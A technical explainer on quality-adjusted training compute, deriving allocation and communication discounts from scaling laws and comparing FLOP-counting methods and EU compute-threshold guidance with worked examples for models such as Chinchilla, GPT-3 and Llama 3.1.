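# Quality-adjusted compute: discounting training FLOP for model size, overtraining and communication losses

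## What quality-adjusted compute measures

Quality-adjusted compute estimates how many operations a training run would have needed to produce an equally good AI model if it had taken place at a single site and balanced model size and training data well. It discounts the total number of operations in the actual run, because two runs can use the same number and produce models of different quality.

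The best-known pair of such runs comes from DeepMind, which first trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. It then used the same amount of compute, about 5.76 × 10²³ operations, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). On a test set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. Chinchilla also answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions, 7.6 percentage points more than Gopher.

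Runs can also differ in how their machines communicate. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 550 million parameters, each trained on 11 billion tokens. When all the machines exchanged results at every step, the final loss was 2.653. When eight copies of the model trained separately and merged every 30 steps, it was 2.698.

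A forecaster who plots model quality against training operations would put Gopher and Chinchilla at the same point on the horizontal axis, and the difference in their quality would look like noise even though its cause is known. Regulators have a related problem, since some legal thresholds count training operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and because a developer can estimate compute before training starts. They also call compute a very crude proxy, since none of the three correlations is perfect. An adjusted figure could tighten the correlation between compute and loss, but not the other two.

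### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A language model is a large set of numbers, its *parameters*, arranged in a fixed structure. Training gradually changes these numbers until the model predicts text well. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats.

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Loss* measures the model's error on text held out from training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the perplexities for Chinchilla and Gopher correspond to losses of about 1.97 and 2.05.

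*FLOP* means floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip carries out. Here it always means a total, not a speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 chip has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Raw compute* is the total for a whole training run before any discount. The network has to run on every token, so raw compute is roughly proportional to N × D (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, *Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026).

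### Why a fixed budget has a best split

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final losses and fit a curve through them. Hoffmann and colleagues used this form:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by training on finite data. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

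With a fixed compute budget, N × D is also fixed, so a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the number of training tokens. This reduces the size penalty but increases the data penalty. The data penalty dominates when the model is very large for its budget, and the size penalty dominates when it is very small. The loss is lowest somewhere in between, and a run at that point is *compute-optimal*. A smaller model trained on more tokens with the same compute is *overtrained*, and a larger one trained on fewer tokens is *undertrained*. A developer may choose to overtrain, accepting a somewhat higher loss, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

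Hoffmann and colleagues located the loss minimum directly by training models of various sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and plotting final loss against size. Each curve had a clear minimum, and as the budget increased, the optimal N and D grew in about equal proportion. Two other methods of fitting their 400-odd runs gave similar answers. They estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, which meant Gopher was at least four times too large. They trained Chinchilla to test this.

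Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher may come from its different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), slightly modified tokeniser and slightly different mix of text. The two models' compute was also only approximately equal. Going by the rounded figures, N × D is about 17% higher for Chinchilla. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, so the valleys at the nine smaller budgets are better evidence that a best split exists. The Chinchilla run adds a check that the prediction still held at a budget nearly 200 times the largest of those nine.

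Such checks are useful because a fitted exponent describes a particular family of models over the measured range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show how a forecast's uncertainty grows with distance from that range. They also show that if the excess loss (the part above the floor) falls with compute to the power −α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. For an illustrative exponent of 0.15, that is about 100 times as much. Two nearly equal losses can therefore correspond to very different amounts of compute, which is a good reason to state the difference in FLOP.

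### Why machines must exchange updates

A single A100 would need about 58 years to do Gopher's training computation, even at its full rated speed, which no real run reaches, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. They usually use data-parallel training, in which each group of machines holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and computes how the parameters should change to lower the loss on that share. The groups then average these changes and all apply the same result. Without this exchange, each group would end up with a separate model trained on a fraction of the data.

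The exchange involves a lot of data, because an update contains a number for every parameter. Fast links inside one data centre can carry it at each step. Links between distant sites are much slower, but developers have reasons to use several sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* points out that a run spread over regions can draw on more electric power. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* lists training across more clusters as one option once runs can no longer get longer.

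Methods such as DiLoCo, which Charles and colleagues studied, cope with slow links by communicating less often. Each copy of the model, or *replica*, takes H training steps on its own. The machines then average the replicas' changes since the last merge, use that average to update the shared model, and restart every replica from the updated model. Between merges the replicas diverge, as each fits its own share of the text a little more closely. Compressing the updates also saves bandwidth, but makes them slightly inaccurate. With either approach, the chips perform all of the arithmetic, but the model may improve less than it would have with a full exchange at every step.

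### The definition

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combines the two kinds of loss in two multiplications:

$$C_{\text{local}} = C_{\text{raw}} \times \eta$$

$$C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{local}} \times \chi$$

Rahman devised the measure to judge how far dispersed training could reach the scale that compute rules address.

The *communication factor* η is the share of compute that remains useful when replicas merge rarely or exchange compressed updates. It is the product of several factors, one for each source of loss, and equals 1 for a run with full exchange at every step. Multiplying raw compute by η gives *local-equivalent compute*, the amount the same training would have taken with the machines in one place and full exchange at every step.

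The *allocation factor* χ is the compute that a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute actually spent. It is calculated from a scaling law and the run's N and D. It is 1 for a compute-optimal run and below 1 for an overtrained or undertrained one. For example, a hypothetical run with 10²⁴ raw FLOP, an η of 0.7 and a χ of 0.8 has 7 × 10²³ FLOP of local-equivalent compute and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP of quality-adjusted compute.

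The two 550-million-parameter runs can be used to estimate η. Charles and colleagues also trained data-parallel models of other sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the 335-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.784. The data-parallel model with 550 million parameters had a loss of 2.653. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives about 465 million parameters for a data-parallel model that matches the eight-replica loss of 2.698. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of N, so training that model would take roughly 70% as much compute. η for the eight-replica run is therefore about 0.7, which means that a 1.7% higher loss is equivalent to losing nearly 30% of the compute. The penalty varies between runs. At 2.4 billion parameters, two replicas ended with a marginally lower loss than data-parallel training (2.323 against 2.326), which would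 put η slightly above 1.

Quality-adjusted compute is measured in FLOP of a *reference recipe*, the centralised, compute-optimal training procedure that serves as the standard of comparison. Similarly, *SNOO* (2025), a paper on a new optimiser, reports "compute factors", the compute a baseline needs to reach the new method's loss divided by the compute the new method used. Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the architecture of current language models, with older LSTM networks. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They conclude that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

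Tuning is also part of the recipe. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried to fit scaling laws to small models (4 to 34 million parameters), varying how many training configurations they searched at each model size. They saw no law with 4 configurations and got an accurate one only with 256. A badly tuned reference needs more FLOP to reach any given loss, which would make every run measured against it look better than it should. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes a more general case for keeping the reference fixed, since redefining compute can otherwise hide an engineering gain.

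### Effective compute, utilisation and benchmark scores

*Effective compute* is the measure most easily confused with this one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it as training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms or data have cut the compute needed for a given capability. That factor includes all such improvements since a baseline date, so effective compute can be far larger than raw compute. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examine (and think overstated at small scales) puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Quality-adjusted compute excludes gains from new algorithms and, apart from odd cases like the two-replica run above, is never larger than raw compute.

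The two measures overlap in how they account for the allocation of compute between model size and training data. Before Chinchilla, many developers followed a scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues and trained larger models on less text. Gundlach and colleagues count the switch to Chinchilla's proportions as an algorithmic advance, worth a factor of 3.7 in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023. Multiplying a quality-adjusted figure by an efficiency gain that already includes this switch counts the effect of allocation twice.

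Effective compute is also harder to measure. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it because there was no standard method and because it depends on the performance of a finished model. A developer plans N, D and the interval between merges before a run, so it can calculate quality-adjusted compute in advance if it has a suitable scaling law and an estimate of η.

*Utilisation* is the rate at which the machines process tokens, times the FLOP per token, divided by the peak rate of the chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests aiming for more than 40%, and gives communication as one reason why utilisation falls as models grow. Halving utilisation doubles the training time but yields the same model, so quality-adjusted compute doesn't discount for it. On a slow network, though, there is a trade-off between utilisation and η. Waiting for a full exchange at every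 step lowers utilisation and keeps η at 1, while merging rarely keeps the chips busy but may lower η. Raw compute has to be the arithmetic actually performed, since a figure based on the chips' peak speed would include their idle time.

Benchmark scores measure what a finished model can do on particular tasks, and they follow loss only loosely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found in existing data that task performance fitted a linear scaling law closely in 39% of cases. But later work by Lourie, Cho and colleagues relies on a more encouraging result, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same. Two runs with the same quality-adjusted compute and the same data should therefore end up about equally capable, but if one used mostly computer code and the other mostly news articles, equal figures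 imply very little about their relative capability. Fine-tuning after pretraining can also raise scores considerably, and a scaling law for pretraining loss does not account for this gain.

### The steps of the calculation

1. **Count.** Find the raw compute of the run, either from N and D or from records of what the chips did.
2. **Discount for allocation.** Choose a scaling law, use it to predict the loss for the run's N and D, and find the smallest compute with which an optimal run would reach that loss. Divide this by the raw compute to get χ.
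3. **Discount for communication.** Estimate η from the number of replicas, the synchronisation interval H and the degree of compression, preferably with experiments on similar models. For a run with full exchange at every step, η is 1.
4. **Combine.** Multiply raw compute by η and by χ. The order makes no difference to the result, but multiplying does assume that poor allocation and poor communication do not make each other worse.
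5. **Compare.** Set the result beside the quality-adjusted compute of other runs, or beside a threshold, after checking that both sides use the same reference recipe.

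## Counting the raw operations of a training run

Developers and outside analysts estimate the raw compute of a training run either from the size of the model and the amount of text, or from the chips used and the hours they ran. The two methods use different information, so one can serve as a check on the other.

### Counting from parameters and tokens

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for every token, or 2N for the *forward pass*, which produces the prediction. Training also needs a *backward pass*, which works out how each parameter should change. At every layer, the backward pass consists of two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and the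 other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each costs another 2N, so the two passes together cost 6N per token. Over D tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Recent work such as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts about twice as many operations for the backward pass as for the forward pass. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include repeated tokens in D, so a model that goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

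The formula leaves out most of the operations in *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its text window (the *context*). These comparisons use no parameters, so N doesn't account for them, and the number of operations per token grows with the length of the context. For a standard architecture, Kaplan and colleagues' count implies that the comparisons add a fraction n/(12d) to the total, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so the comparisons add about 4% at a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072.

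Other researchers count twice as many operations for attention, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points out. The lower figure suits software that skips comparisons with later tokens, which are half the total and which a language model can't use. Nvidia's benchmarking notes for Llama 3.1 405B give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than 6N per token, which fits the higher figure.

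The European Commission's guidelines misstate the condition for ignoring attention. Kaplan and colleagues require the model's *width* to be well above one twelfth of the context length. The guidelines instead compare the *number of parameters* with that figure, a test that practically any language model passes.

Embeddings are a smaller problem for large models. A language model has one matrix that turns tokens into numbers and often another that turns its final numbers into word probabilities. The input matrix is a lookup table and takes almost no arithmetic, while the output matrix needs the usual two operations per parameter in the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*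 (2026), the two matrices hold 15% to 67% of all parameters. Researchers fit scaling laws to small models, so whether N includes embeddings matters for the fit even when it hardly affects the large run under study. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the omission of embeddings as a main reason published scaling exponents disagree. The later calculation of χ has to use the same definition of N as the scaling law.

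Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with a count of every major operation, including embeddings and attention, for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An analyst who knows N and D can therefore expect 6ND to be within about 10% of the full count, unless much of the training used very long contexts.

### Counting from chips and hours

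The other method multiplies four numbers:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The peak rate is on the chip's data sheet, listed for each number format. Utilisation is harder to find. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Guessing 40% for a run that achieved 20% would double the operation count. Utilisation depends on the network connecting the chips as well as on the chips themselves. In an example from *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024), each H100 chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others in its machine but only 100 with chips in other machines.

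This method works for any training procedure, even those without a simple formula. Its weakness is that you can't tell from total chip-hours which part of the work used them.

The two methods are also not fully independent. Developers usually derive utilisation from token throughput and the FLOP per token, so multiplying chip-hours by it recovers the parameter-based count. Meta trained its earlier LLaMA 65B at about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips, from which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49.46%. Over 21 days, that gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while 6ND gives 5.5 × 10²³. This agreement mainly confirms that the hours and the tokens come from the same run, and is only weak evidence that either count is right.

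### Llama 3.1 405B counted both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, using a 16-bit number format, according to *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model. The parameter-based count is:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This matches the training budget that Meta published. Erben and colleagues also report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% higher, which accounts for attention and for the roughly 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens.

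For the hardware-based count, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 hours, or 78 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Meta reported about 40% utilisation in the main phase of training.

1. 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. Multiplied by 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this is 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the peak rate.
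3. Multiplied by 0.40, it is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The result is 16% above 6ND and 8% above the detailed count. Attention accounts for about half of the gap with 6ND. Hardware breakdowns probably explain little of the rest, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures, which occurred about once every three hours, reduced utilisation by only 1%. The remainder could come from rounding in the utilisation figure, phases that ran less efficiently than the main one, or hours used for fine-tuning.

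### Idle time

The last step, multiplying by utilisation, is easy to forget. Without it, the count for Llama includes the chips' idle time and comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶, nearly three times the 6ND figure. At 40% utilisation, Heim and Koessler's A100 would likewise perform only about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a week.

The opposite mistake is to multiply 6ND by utilisation. 6ND includes only the arithmetic that the model and the text require, so there is no idle time to remove. Multiplying it by 0.40 gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Llama. If an analyst made one mistake for one run and the opposite mistake for an identical run, the two estimates would differ sevenfold.

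Slow links between sites can lead to the same error at a later step. A correct count of raw compute already excludes time spent waiting for updates, so lowering η for the same delay would count that delay twice.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap is less than one standard deviation above the average. If some of the utilisation figures came from token throughput, the estimates in those pairs share an input, and independent estimates might differ more.

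The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower. An annex to the study names the harmonic mean instead, which differs by little more than 1% at this ratio. For Llama, the geometric mean of the two counts is 4.1 × 10²⁵, close to the detailed figure.

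Averaging is a poor remedy when one of the estimates is wrong, though. The European Commission's guidelines estimate that "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100 hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. To reach that total under 6ND, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either utilisation was far below 50% or many of the hours went into something other than ordinary training of that model. Averaging would carry part of this error into the result. A gap this large is a good reason to look for its cause, as Erben and colleagues also recommend when estimates diverge widely.

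They round the 18% up to 20% and propose that developers need not track techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for the details. Many techniques fall far below this. One fine-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. But the exemption always lowers the count, whereas a measurement error can raise or lower it. A developer who leaves out a full 20% reports 80% of the total, so the true figure is 25% higher than the reported one.

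### Choices that change the count

Some disagreements concern what to count, and better measurement can't settle them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes recommendations in its *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues build on these, but their study is outside advice, not the European Commission's position. The Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, are the most recent official guidance in the EU. They do not require the geometric mean, and developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate.

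| Choice | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations repeated to save memory | Standard formula leaves them out | Leave out | May leave out |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Count active parameters only | No separate rule | Count the operations in each pass |
| 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |
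| Frozen parameters | 4 operations instead of 6 | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out | May leave out exploratory work |
| Merged models | Count a shared base once and add the separate training | Count everything if the parts then train together | Include the training of all the merged weights |

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, developers often delete these and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, a third more. (A formula for training time from the developers of Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, includes this factor of 8.) The repetition doesn't improve the model, so quality-adjusted compute should exclude it. A hardware-based count should therefore use a utilisation figure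 based on the operations the model requires, because one based on everything the chips executed would include the repeats.

**Active parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its raw compute is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if we count active parameters and 2.4 × 10²⁵ if we count all of them. Only the lower figure is limited to operations the model actually performs. The Commission's version of 6ND uses total parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for a mixture-of-experts model depends on the scaling law.

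Chips do arithmetic faster at lower numerical precision. The H100's peak rate is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Llama was trained in 16-bit, so a hardware-based count that used the 8-bit rate would be twice as high as it should be. When jobs at different precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the rate for the shortest format, accepting that this may overestimate the total.

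The argument for counting all operations equally is that, for the same FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. Extending this argument to 4-bit arithmetic requires more evidence, because the rounding is far coarser. If coarse rounding harms a model, neither η nor χ as defined will reflect it, since η covers compressed *updates* between machines and χ covers the split between N and D.

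Erben and colleagues also depart from their own rule when they discuss BitNet, a type of model with one-bit parameters. They suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy per operation, not the number of operations. Counting every operation equally would lower the 6 by much less.

**Frozen parameters.** Developers sometimes keep part of a model fixed while they train the rest, for example when they add image input to a language model. The chips still use a frozen parameter in the forward pass and to carry gradients back to earlier layers, but they skip the two operations per token that would compute the parameter's own gradient. The formula becomes (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D. With 10 billion trained parameters out of 100 billion, the count is 30% below 6ND. This formula overcounts if all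 the frozen layers come before the trained ones, because the backward pass can then stop before it reaches them, and each frozen parameter needs only two operations per token.

All three documents allow developers to leave out discarded branches, meaning experiments that contribute only knowledge to the final model. A parameter-based count excludes them automatically, but an analyst working from a cluster's total chip-hours has to subtract them. Excluding them also matches the reference recipe, whose FLOP count omits the search for good training settings.

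If two models train separately from the same base and a developer then averages their parameters, Erben and colleagues count the base's training operations once and add those from both periods of separate training. Likewise, in a distributed run, D is the total number of tokens that all replicas process.

The sharpest disagreement is over mixture-of-experts models assembled from existing models. Erben and colleagues would count only the constituent model with the most training compute, partly for practicality, so a model assembled from ten that each used 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the weights, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. This tenfold difference is far larger than any likely measurement error, so a figure for such a model is hard to interpret without knowing which counting rule was used.

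### The error that raw compute passes on

Quality-adjusted compute is a product, so a 20% error in raw compute causes a 20% error in the result, even if η and χ are exact. When N and D are known and contexts are of ordinary length, the error in raw compute is up to about 10%. A hardware-based count can easily be off by 10% to 20% with a reported utilisation, as with Llama, and by a factor of two with a guessed one.

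Comparisons are least reliable when the FLOP counts come from different methods. For Gopher, 6ND with 300 billion tokens gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³, based on 325 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 5.76 × 10²³, and their own more detailed calculation gives 6.3 × 10²³. Chinchilla's count under 6ND is 5.9 × 10²³, so Gopher used between 14% less and 7% more compute than Chinchilla, depending on the figure used for Gopher. If both counts use the same formula, much of the error cancels in the ratio.

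If an analyst knows N and the chip-hours but not D, and infers D as C/6N, any error in C also affects χ. For an overtrained model, overestimating C makes the training look more lopsided and lowers χ, which partly offsets the error in C. For an undertrained model, the same overestimate raises χ and compounds the error.

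## Calculating the discount for model size and training length

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* defines the allocation factor χ but gives no formula for it. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is enough to derive one.

### From a loss formula to a compute ratio

Only the last two terms of that formula depend on the developer's choices. Call their sum R, the reducible loss:

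$$R = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

**Find the best split.** With a fixed budget C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so R depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest R:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With compute fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty then falls by about α percent, and the data penalty rises by about β percent. At the optimum, the absolute changes in the two penalties cancel.

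**Solve for the model size.** Combining this condition with ND = C/6 gives:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues state this result, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) works through the calculus line by line. The two exponents add to 1, so the product of N and D is always C/6. G shifts the split towards parameters or tokens.

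**Find the lowest reachable R.** Putting the optimal N and D back into R makes both terms shrink with the same power of C, which leaves a single power law:

$$R^{*}(C) = K\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad K = A\,G^{-\alpha} + B\,G^{\beta}$$

**Invert it.** R\* gives the best loss for a budget. The calculation of χ needs the budget for a given loss, so solve for C and divide by the compute actually spent:

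$$C_{\text{opt}} = 6\left(\frac{K}{R}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \chi = \frac{C_{\text{opt}}}{6ND}$$

The loss floor E is the same for both runs, so equal L means equal R, and the value of E doesn't matter. This holds only because the formula also predicts the loss of the actual run. An analyst who starts from a *measured* loss has to subtract E to get R, so any error in E carries into R.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, do start from measured losses. They trained small models on text in which 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents, then estimated how much compute a run without repetition would have needed to reach the same loss. Their inversion has the same form, with L − E in place of R. Because they fitted their curve, including its floor, to only six runs, they treat the resulting compute ratios as point estimates.

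χ doesn't account for the compute lost to repeated data. In their experiment, a 344-million-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, with the most damaging pattern of repeats, performed only as well as a repetition-free run that used 67% of the compute. The formula above would still give it a χ of about 1, because D includes repeated tokens and its N and D were therefore close to optimal.

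### The constants

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the optimum, but only the fitted loss formula can also estimate the penalty for training away from it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the colours and positions of points in a published plot and refitted the formula. It found that the original constants described those runs poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. In the refit, the size penalty has A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, the data penalty has B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658, and the floor E is 1.8172.

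The refit gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. N counts all parameters, including an embedding matrix. Schaeffer and colleagues reconstructed the sizes of the original models from their layer dimensions and found discrepancies of up to 15%, but none that changed the fit much.

With these constants, G = 0.1196, K = 1,967.9 and γ = 0.1783. The inversion raises K/R to the power 1/γ, which is 5.61, so a 1% difference in reducible loss corresponds to a difference of about 5.6% in compute.

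### GPT-3, line by line

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

1. The size penalty is 482.01 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 = 0.0593.
2. The data penalty is 2,085.43 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 0.1321.
3. Their sum is R = 0.1913.
4. K/R = 1,967.9 / 0.1913 ≈ 10,284.
5. Raised to the power 5.609, this is 3.19 × 10²².
6. Multiplied by 6, it gives C_opt = 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP.
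7. The actual run took 6ND = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so χ = 1.92 / 3.15 = 0.61.

According to the refit, a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on about 780 billion tokens would have reached the same loss as GPT-3 with 39% less compute. GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Its data penalty is more than twice its size penalty, as the first two lines show, whereas at the optimum the size and data penalties are nearly equal (51% and 49% of R).

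### Seven models

The table shows the same calculation for other models. Hoffmann and colleagues list N and D for the first three, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The fourth column compares each model's tokens per parameter with the optimal ratio for its compute budget.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Ratio relative to optimum | 6ND (FLOP) | χ | Optimal compute for the same loss (FLOP) |
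|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1/11 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.61 | 1.92 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1/17 | 5.04 × 10²³ | 0.50 | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 | 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.00 | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 15 | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 103 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.18 | 1.31 × 10²³ |
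| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 2.3 | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 0.94 | 3.56 × 10²⁵ |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.8 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.00 | 4.8 × 10²³ |

The table includes the first six models, from 2020 to 2024, because both their N and D are public. Covenant-72B is an open model from 2026. Rahman gives its size and total compute, and dividing the compute by 6N gives the token count. Its replicas trained on separate machines and exchanged compressed updates, so it also needs a discount η, which the table leaves out.

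Gopher and Chinchilla, the models whose comparison made compute-optimal training famous, differ by 17% in raw compute under 6ND but by a factor of 2.3 in quality-adjusted compute.

Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3, yet the refit predicts a slightly higher reducible loss for it, 0.205 compared with 0.191. The refit predicts the loss each model would have if its N and D were used with DeepMind's text and 2022 training methods, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 was the better model. χ doesn't account for better data or training methods.

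### A check against Rahman's figures

Rahman prints no formula, but his results table includes some values of χ for comparison. One entry is for a model with 160 billion parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute, η = 0.37 and χ = 0.625. Dividing the compute by η gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP, and dividing that by 6N gives D = 28.2 trillion tokens. With this N and D, the steps above produce R = 0.0862 and χ = 0.62.

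The small gap could be due to rounding, since the compute figure has only two digits. But rounding doesn't explain the gap in another entry, for 250 billion parameters and about 166 trillion tokens, where the inversion gives 0.316 and Rahman has 0.321.

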